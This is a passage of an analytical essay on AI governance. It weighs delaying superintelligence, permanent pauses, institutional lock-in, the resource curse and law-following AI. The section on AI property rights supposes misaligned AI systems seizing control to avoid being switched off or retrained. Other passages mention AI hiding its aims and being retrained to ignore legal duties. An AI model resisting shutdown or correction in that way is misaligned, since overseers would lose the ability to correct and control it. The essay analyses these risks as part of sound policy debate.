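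Carlsmith observes that technical research seldom goes backwards, whereas power can easily become more concentrated during a pause. A delay could therefore improve safety while making politics worse. The length of a delay also limits what governments can do with it. In two years a parliament could pass a law on automated decisions but would have little time to see how it worked. In ten years it could also see how companies evaded the law and amend it twice.

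### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence could end almost all disease and ageing at once, each year of delay would lead to about 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. The actual number would be lower, since new treatments have to be tested, manufactured and delivered, and people could keep using narrower AI for medical research during the delay, though Carlsmith expects these tools to provide fewer of superintelligence's benefits than their advocates hope. But each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. A one-year delay that reduced the risk by a full point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused, even if superintelligence were as good at medicine as Bostrom hopes.

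People also have to survive the wait. Bostrom thinks AI a little short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, because it could help people make biological weapons or lead to war. If h doubled to 1.5%, the best delay in the example would fall from 8.6 years to 5.3.

Carlsmith worries most that a slowdown would give too much power to whoever enforced it. He sees less danger of this within one country, where a regulator can approve an AI model without owning it, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. No neutral body of that kind exists between rival states. They might have to merge their AI projects into one, or one country might use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. The entrepreneur Max Hodak makes a similar objection in *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). After the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks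 called for a pause in training the most advanced models, Hodak said a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, in a company or government that got far ahead of everyone else. The risk that a delay concentrates power depends on the kind of delay. A company that pauses to use its own lead for safety work needs no authority over anyone else, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive.

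A delay could also help authoritarian states. If democracies held back while other countries did not, or if an agreement gave a lagging country time to catch up, the democracies could lose their lead and perhaps face a rival with permanent military dominance. Carlsmith complains that people who work on AI safety are often unwilling to admit this trade-off. An agreement that froze every country in its present position would avoid the trade-off in principle, but he expects real agreements to reduce the leader's advantage.

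Finally, AI could advance suddenly when the limits were lifted. Suppose a five-year ban stopped large training runs but not progress in hardware and methods. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years and the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, that result would be more than 700 times cheaper by the end of the ban. Progress would probably be slower than that during a ban, but even a much smaller jump would leave people no chance to get used to weaker systems first, and could undo some of the safety gained from the delay. Raising the limits in small steps would reduce this danger.

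### Pauses that might never end

In 2023, Matthew Barnett worried that people might delay AI for too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end. He and his Mechanize colleagues later argued that full automation is inevitable, comparing humanity to a stream that no barrier can stop. His earlier forecast fits badly with that comparison.

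He described several ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI, as many have banned human cloning, or make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. They could also keep extending a temporary pause. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. He thought an extension would be likely by default, since developers cannot prove that an AI system is not hiding its aims. The danger of a sudden jump would also grow with every year of the pause, adding to the reluctance to end it.

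Barnett also argued that a pause lasting many decades would need something like a global police state. Governments cannot close tax havens, and a country would gain much more from breaking an AI ban than from being a tax haven. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, so he saw no reason why training an equally capable machine should stay expensive. A ban would eventually have to cover cheap computers everywhere. *AI pause will likely backfire* cites this argument and concludes that enforcement would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

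This objection is strong against a fifty-year pause but much weaker against a five-year one, during which inspectors could still concentrate on large data centres. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad. He agreed that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but found the arguments for expecting one too abstract and remote from the behaviour of real systems. The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of evidence he said was missing, though it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

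The economist Robin Hanson is more hostile to pauses of any length. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* he notes that societies usually deal with harmful agents through legal liability or the threat of retaliation. He writes that what some people call a "pause" would be strong global regulation of who may make or use powerful AI and what it may do. In *This Time Is Always Different* he argues that regions which blocked big changes have on average done badly, and that people always have reasons to think the latest change is the exception. He claims that no committee able to block such a change has ever held it back until it seemed good and then allowed it. He adds that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause.

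Barnett's essay includes apparent counterexamples. Biologists stopped some research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it under new rules, and the United States paused funding for certain virus experiments in 2014 and later lifted the pause. Hanson could reply that these were small changes compared with AI. His point about learning applies to a ban on AI as a whole, but under a limit on new training runs, people would keep using and studying existing systems. One reader told Hanson that haste was making AI companies careless, and guessed that foolish mistakes accounted for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. A pause could reduce that part of the risk without any new discovery.

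Hanson also regards AI systems as humanity's descendants, who will naturally disagree with their ancestors and win conflicts with them. He therefore accepts some outcomes that others count as failures, so his r is lower than theirs and he gains less from a delay.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its advocates say, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies that AI advances quickly only because of heavy investment, and that a pause would probably frighten investors away. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. This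 is a good reason to expect a delay to last longer than planned, but not to expect it to last forever, because even slow improvement would make AI cheaper to build each year.

The example gives a rough limit for this risk. For an individual, the best delay raises the chance of success from 80% to about 90%. Even if a permanent halt were as bad as a failed launch, the delay would be worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 11%. Barnett's 10% to 50% is for any open-ended restriction that delays AI by more than ten years, so it cannot be compared directly with this limit. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would make a permanent halt less likely, though it could also expire too soon.

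### Human values also change

Some people want a delay mainly so that humanity keeps control of its future. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, questioned in a forum exchange whether humanity has ever had such control. When people took up farming, their societies became less equal and many came to accept slavery, though nobody chose this for the species. He thinks the new values mostly came from the new technology and the economy it created. He also thinks AI could turn out much worse by today's standards than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers, but he treats that as separate from whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome than their ancestors had.

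One participant asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stood still. Garfinkel said they certainly would not. Another participant pointed out that culture can matter a great deal without new technology, since for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China. Garfinkel agreed, but thought technology mattered more over longer periods. He guessed that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

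In a post that the participants discussed, Hanson saw no special reason to worry about AI's values, because human culture can already produce an enormous range of values. Garfinkel disagreed because human biology strongly favours some values over others, and an AI system need not share those tendencies. For example, parents in every human generation so far have loved their children, whatever else they believed.

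If Garfinkel is right, a delay would keep the values that guide society within human limits for longer, but it would not preserve the values people hold today. After a 60-year delay, most of the voters deciding whether to hand power to AI would have been born after the delay began, and they might want things that today's voters would find appalling. A delay would do even less for someone who wants her own values to guide the distant future, since her grandchildren may reject them before AI governs society. Someone who mainly wants people to keep arguing about their values and changing them for themselves would gain that for as long as the delay lasted, and would gain more only if people used the time to secure terms that let them continue doing so under AI.

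## Whether better institutions matter more than timing

A delay improves the terms on which AI governs only if people use it to build better institutions. Some people therefore think institutions deserve most of the effort and timing matters much less. Better institutions have rules that more effectively constrain the powerful, protect rights, treat like cases alike and let people correct errors.

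The argument for putting better institutions ahead of timing is that AI will eventually do most of the work of government, and that a delay can postpone this by years or at most a few decades. The rules in force when AI takes over that work may last much longer. Better rules would then benefit many more generations than a delay, which would help only the people who lived through it.

The value of better institutions depends heavily on how long their rules last. Suppose someone values a year under human government one unit more than a year under AI government. A ten-year delay is then worth ten units to her. A reform that closed 2% of the gap between the two would be worth just as much if it lasted 500 years. If a later government repealed it after 20 years, it would have to close half the gap to be worth as much. This comparison leaves out safety, which is the main reason most advocates of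 delay give for it.

### How AI could hold an institution to its rules

States have changed their rules because leaders died, supporters rebelled, enemies invaded or new technology favoured different values. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person could remove most of these causes. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that nobody can change it from within. The paper argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution that used such AI to preserve its rules, it could last for millions of years.

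A better institution would first have to preserve what its rules meant. The writers of the Bible didn't record enough of their views for us to know what they would say about dilemmas that new technology has created. An AI system could discuss thousands of borderline cases with the people who wrote a law and then apply their intentions to new ones. If a parliament promised every refused claimant a hearing in front of a person, for example, the system could later explain what the parliament meant by "hearing".

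The institution would also need to copy this knowledge without errors. It could store several copies and go by the majority. If each copy had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, a majority of three would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases and a majority of five about once in 100,000. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep them in many places.

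Even a perfectly copied system may drift, because its goals can change as it learns from experience. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever a new or important question arises. Several copies could receive different briefings and then discuss the answer. The institution could also regularly reset systems that do routine work to a tested state. The disability benefit agency, for example, could reset its system every night. Majority votes among copies would remove random drift, but not a change that the same evidence caused in every copy. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such evidence, if necessary by halting philosophy or even technological progress.

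Finally, a dominant institution would have to survive its opponents. Loyal AI soldiers would not join a coup, and the institution would have the resources to watch anyone who might build a rival. Foreign enemies are harder to rule out. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it, so lasting lock-in would probably require something close to a world government.

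*AGI and Lock-in* makes a good case that very durable rules are possible, though with less confidence about alignment and drift than about copying. It does not claim that such rules are likely. It also suggests that stability could come gradually, with a dominant group first securing its rule for a few decades and then for a few hundred years. In that case people or AI systems could keep amending the rules long after AI had begun to govern, and a law passed in 2030 would matter less than who had the power to change it.

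There are still reasons to expect some early commitments to last. If AI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, leaders might need unusually firm structures just to live out their natural lifetimes. Small annual risks also add up. A society with a 0.1% chance of lock-in each year would have a 63% chance of lock-in within 1,000 years and a more than 99% chance within 5,000.

Lock-in could protect good rules as well as bad ones. A society might make only its elections and basic rights permanent, and let voters change everything else. This suggests that reformers should care most about the rules for changing rules. A bad law on welfare benefits does limited harm if a later parliament can repeal it, but a clause that lets one person rewrite the instructions of every government AI system could make all the other laws worthless.

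### What happened in states that live from oil

The closest evidence for the claim that institutional quality decides outcomes comes from countries that rely on oil and minerals. Their governments depend less on their people's work, as governments funded by AI would. These countries have on average grown more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. But Norway and Botswana grew rich, while Nigeria and Zambia did badly.

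Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), explain the difference by what institutions reward. In their model, entrepreneurs can either run businesses or become grabbers, who spend their time capturing income from resources through political influence or corruption. Let q be the amount of resource income a producer receives for every dollar a grabber receives. Nobody becomes a grabber if q is at least

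R / (R + P),

where R is the country's income from resources and P is the profit entrepreneurs would make if they all produced. With R at $30 billion and P at $70 billion, the threshold is 0.3. If new discoveries raise R to $210 billion, it rises to 0.75, so institutions that coped with a modest windfall may fail under a large one. If income from AI dwarfed the profits people could make without it, the same formula would require nearly perfect institutions.

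To test the model, Mehlum and colleagues compared the growth of 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They measured resource wealth by the share of raw materials exported in national income in 1970. Their index of institutional quality ran from 0 to 1 and averaged scores for the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government would break its contracts. They also took account of initial income, openness to trade and investment. The estimated effect of resource wealth on yearly growth was

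−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

By this estimate, a country with an institutional quality score of 0.5 grows about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical country if it exports raw materials worth an extra tenth of its income. After 25 years, that leaves it roughly 15% poorer. The harm disappears at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached. Even at a perfect score, the extra exports add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, so good institutions mostly prevented a loss.

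The threshold changes with the sample and the resource:

| Countries and resource | Effect of resources at zero quality | Added effect at full quality | Score at which the harm ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 countries, all raw materials | −14.34 | 15.40 | 0.93 |
| 87 countries, minerals only | −17.71 | 29.43 | 0.60 |
| 59 countries outside Africa, all raw materials | −10.92 | 11.01 (not significant at the 5% level) | 0.99 |

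Mehlum and colleagues conclude from the last row that the pattern is not limited to Africa, since the signs stay the same. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence outside Africa is clearly weaker.

Later researchers questioned the measurements. *Constitutions and the Resource Curse* (2007) points out that growth may improve a country's institutional scores, and that it is unclear which part of the score matters. The measure of resources has a similar problem, because a country whose factories fail will depend more on raw material exports even if it finds no new deposits. Brunnschweiler and Bulte separated this dependence from the stock of resources. They found that dependence had no effect on growth, while larger stocks were associated with better institutions and faster growth.

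Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, combined 402 estimates from 33 studies. About 40% showed that resources harmed growth, 40% found no significant effect and 20% found a benefit. The average effect was negligible. The expanded 2016 version covered 605 estimates and again found only weak support for a general resource curse. However, the 2015 version also found that good institutions made a curse less likely, which supports Mehlum and colleagues' argument about institutions.

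But a state can grow rich while ignoring its citizens. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed the political evidence and found that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power. In his data for 1960 to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Some studies find that oil stabilises existing democracies, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps only rich democracies with strong institutions.

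Ross argues that bad government usually discourages oil drilling, which counts against the idea that bad government causes oil production rather than the reverse. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much mining investment per square kilometre as poorer countries do. *The Institutions Curse*, a book introduced in MUSE Initiative's *Explaining why the economies of many autocracies rely on natural resources*, instead blames institutions that existed before anyone extracted oil. On either account, a country does better if it has good institutions before the oil money arrives. Norway was already an established democracy when companies found its large oil fields in 1969.

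### The intelligence curse

Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies to neglect people they no longer need, as the rulers of some oil states do. They propose technical protection against catastrophes, so that fear of catastrophe does not justify central control of AI. They also propose spreading the assistive tools that Drago favours and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their leverage.

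In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) presents a similar danger as an unlikely extreme, in which rulers undo reforms such as public education and see no reason to support a basic income. He thinks competition policy could help by preventing a few AI companies from dominating the economy.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The growth figures are its least useful part, because Mehlum and colleagues explain slow growth by entrepreneurs who stop producing. Under full automation, machines would keep producing no matter what human entrepreneurs did. Ross's findings on political power apply better, but only if oil protects rulers by making them less dependent on their people. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), he reports considerable disagreement about how oil causes harm.

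AI could be worse than oil in some respects. Rulers of oil states still need police officers and clerks, who might turn against them, but AI could do those jobs. Oil states also sell to countries whose economies run on human work, and citizens of oil states can see how people live there. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system after seeing richer and happier societies abroad. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there might be no such example.

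The money would also go to different people. An oil state controls the land its oil comes from, while a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, own the leading AI models. A country that imported AI could lose wage tax revenue and gain little from AI, which would leave it worse off than an oil state. Carvalho warns that AI companies could punish such a country by cutting off access, much as workers now pressure a government by striking.

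The comparison with oil is too pessimistic in other respects. People can copy an openly available AI model at almost no cost, whereas few can own an oil well. Many oil states had weak institutions when they struck oil, while the United States has had elections and independent courts for more than two centuries. The evidence on oil gives some hope that such institutions can survive a windfall, as long as AI doesn't weaken them in ways that oil could not.

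### Property and contracts for AI

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They propose these institutions for human safety, to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace even if alignment fails. Their case therefore does not depend on whether AI has moral claims.

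The argument starts with people and AI systems that want different things. People can switch the systems off or retrain them, and the systems might seize control to prevent that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 a year if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

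Legal rights make trade possible. An AI system could sell its research and keep the payment, and people could rely on it to deliver. If trade is worth 4 a year to each side, peace is worth 7, more than the 5 from a successful attack. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace is stable as long as each side expects the other to keep it. A promise to treat AI systems kindly would do less, because people would lose nothing by breaking it.

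The scheme works only while both sides gain enough. In the example, trade has to be worth more than 2 a year to the AI. If people eventually produced nothing that AI systems wanted, or if the systems could take the land and energy they had been buying, they would again gain more by attacking than by trading. Courts could then help only if the state were strong enough to enforce their judgments against AI.

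Giving AI systems rights could also hasten a peaceful loss of human power. A system that could save and invest might in time own much of the economy and use its wealth to influence elections. Governments could ban political spending by AI and tax its profits, but they would have to enforce those rules against systems that were growing richer. The proposal is therefore best suited to a period in which AI is dangerous but still needs people.

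### When no one is left to refuse an order

Good laws depend on people to carry them out, and sometimes to refuse bad orders. In *Liberty by Design*, the programmer Jordan Fisher (2025) lists more than a dozen such informal checks that automation would remove. Staff can refuse a task, resign, or tell a journalist. Soldiers rarely agree to fire on their fellow citizens. Talented people avoid employers they are ashamed of, so a tyrant often has to choose assistants who are loyal but not very able, whereas AI assistants could be both.

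AI could make illegal schemes much easier to keep secret. If a scheme needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, it has only a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI does the work and only three people know, the chance is 94%.

Some of the checks Fisher lists protect people from the law itself. Police officers ignore minor offences, and judges soften unfair rules. Legislators often set penalties assuming that most offenders will escape. If cameras and software caught every speeding driver, drivers who now pay a $200 fine once in a hundred offences would pay a hundred times as much, although nobody had changed the law.

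A serious objection to relying on institutional quality is that a country may score well on corruption and the rule of law because its officials have good habits. The same constitution could work much less well once AI had replaced those officials, and the scores would not show this.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse to break important laws. They warn of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever controlled them. The law could impose duties on these systems without giving them any rights. If a minister told the benefit agency's system to reject claims from districts that had voted against her, the system would refuse.

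Such an AI system might have objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme. But the department disregarded its own lawyers and a tribunal, and would probably have told the system that the scheme was lawful. The system would then have needed a body outside the department that it could consult, such as a court able to answer within days.

An AI system's duty to obey the law would still allow some orders that a decent person would refuse, and a ruler who controls the legislature could make his orders lawful. Anyone with access to the system could also retrain it to ignore its duties, so outside inspectors would need to check the version the government was actually using.

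Fisher's most famous example shows another limit. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Fisher says Petrov refused to launch nuclear weapons, but Petrov's job was to pass on warnings. Procedure called for him to pass this one on, but he judged that it looked wrong and reported it as a false alarm. A machine that followed the rules exactly might have passed the warning on.

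### Keeping the state and society in balance

In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier build on this argument in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They fear that advanced AI could upset the balance in either direction.

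A tax office with excellent AI could detect every undeclared job and audit its critics first, which would make the state too strong. But if companies and citizens had better AI than the state, they might find loopholes faster than officials could close them, and the state might lose the revenue it needs to protect people. Bullock and colleagues want governments to adopt AI with technical safeguards and to adapt their regulations and institutions as the technology advances.

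This could mean giving courts, legislators, journalists and claimants AI as good as the ministries have. Fisher similarly argues that new laws alone could not restrain a president backed by superintelligence, and that the legislature and judiciary would need their own AI to supervise the executive, with people still in charge. He would design the system assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

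Making it easier to challenge AI decisions would create more work for the courts. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide a million claims a year, and 5% of claimants appeal. If free AI lawyers raised that to 40%, the tribunal would have 400,000 cases instead of 50,000. It could hire eight times as many judges, which few governments would pay for, or let AI decide most appeals. In the second case, a reform meant to check the agency's AI would also give AI real authority in the courts.

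The balance is also hard to measure, so a government could do almost anything and claim to be preserving it. A country would need several suppliers of AI, and at least some people able to work without AI, to keep the ministry, the court and the opposition from sharing the same blind spots.

### Would smarter systems make the problem obsolete?

Some people who expect AI to become vastly more capable than humans think this concern with institutions is misplaced. They argue that governments fail to cooperate largely because nobody is clever enough to find an agreement that suits everyone, or to prove that the others will keep it. Much smarter systems could do both. On this view, people will influence the outcome for a few more decades at most. Whether the AI systems that succeed them share human aims is then largely a technical question, and today's institutional problems will seem as dated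 as those of governments before mass democracy and the internet.

This idea has some merit. Like Wiblin, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could let AI systems enforce an agreement between them. It adds that the rivals could jointly design those systems to represent their compromise.

Intelligence does not remove conflicts of interest. An official who rigs a tender for his cousin understands what he is doing, and a more capable assistant would help him do it better. Someone, perhaps a president, a company's chief executive or a parliament, will also decide whose instructions the first advanced AI systems follow. If human influence ends within decades, the rules for making that decision matter more than almost any others. Believing that ordinary institutions are bound to lose control is also dangerous, because a group that believes this may feel entitled to seize control first.

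So the objection is a good reason to choose reforms carefully. A twenty-year plan to modernise the civil service might be obsolete before anyone finished it, but rules about who may train, instruct and switch off a government's AI systems would take effect when they were most needed.

### Reform needs time

Those rules would also take time to write and test. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its main duties for high-risk systems, which were postponed in 2026, will apply from December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal. If a law proposed in January 2027 took as long, it would apply from September 2033, about three years after Plan A's default date for superintelligence.

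Fisher thinks that neither two years nor ten would be enough, and that reforms must come before strong AI because citizens may be unable to demand them afterwards. He still opposes a policy of only slowing AI down, which he thinks would let China win the race. He wants the United States to automate its government and army while improving oversight. If he is right about how long reform takes, his argument also supports a slowdown that includes China.

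A slowdown, in turn, needs good institutions. Governments can't enforce a limit on training without honest inspectors, or end it sensibly without regulators whom companies and voters trust. The two efforts can compete for money and political attention, and an agency powerful enough to enforce a delay could itself become a threat. But they mostly help each other. Suppose a good outcome requires both a safe transition and acceptable terms. Raising the chance of acceptable terms from 60% to 80% then raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if the chance of a safe transition is 50%, and by 18 points if it is 90%.

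The case for institutions is therefore a poor argument against delay in general, though a better one against a delay that nobody uses for reform. Institutional work is still worthwhile if a government cannot obtain a delay, but a delay without reform could leave the same few people in control of more powerful systems.

### Reforms worth making under every position

People who disagree about whether AI will govern, and when, can agree on reforms that would do little harm if their forecasts are wrong. The reforms below would not slow AI research, so even Barnett and his Mechanize colleagues would have little reason to object.

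| Reform | Benefit if people go on governing | Benefit if AI comes to govern |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide a random sample of cases without AI, and the agency publishes the results | Shows where AI helps and where it makes mistakes | Shows when officials are losing the ability to take decisions back |
| Government AI refuses plainly unlawful orders and reports them to a court | Protects citizens from corrupt officials | Replaces some of the refusals that staff once made |
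| Two independent bodies must approve any change to a government system's training or instructions | Prevents a minister from secretly altering it | Makes it harder for one person to control the state |
| Each transfer of decisions to AI expires unless legislators renew it | Ends failed experiments | Keeps the choice open while voters can still make it |
| Claimants, courts and opposition parties get AI comparable to the government's | Makes appeals and scrutiny easier | Helps people understand and challenge AI decisions |

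Bentham's Bulldog could support these reforms because they would provide the trials he asks for and keep an early handover reversible. Kulveit and colleagues would get earlier evidence that people are losing influence, and Narayanan and Kapoor could defend the reforms as ordinary accountability. For people who want to slow AI down first, the reforms would help prevent existing systems from being given authority during the delay.

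Other proposals fail this test. Giving AI property rights might prevent a war with misaligned systems, but Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns companies would itself be a disaster. He would welcome a ban on automated decisions, but it would frustrate anyone who expects AI to govern better. Permanently building today's moral views into AI would be a mistake on almost any account, because later generations couldn't correct them.

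The first reform is the easiest to start. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year could have its officers decide 1% of them without AI. At an hour per claim, that would take 1,000 hours, less than one officer's working year.
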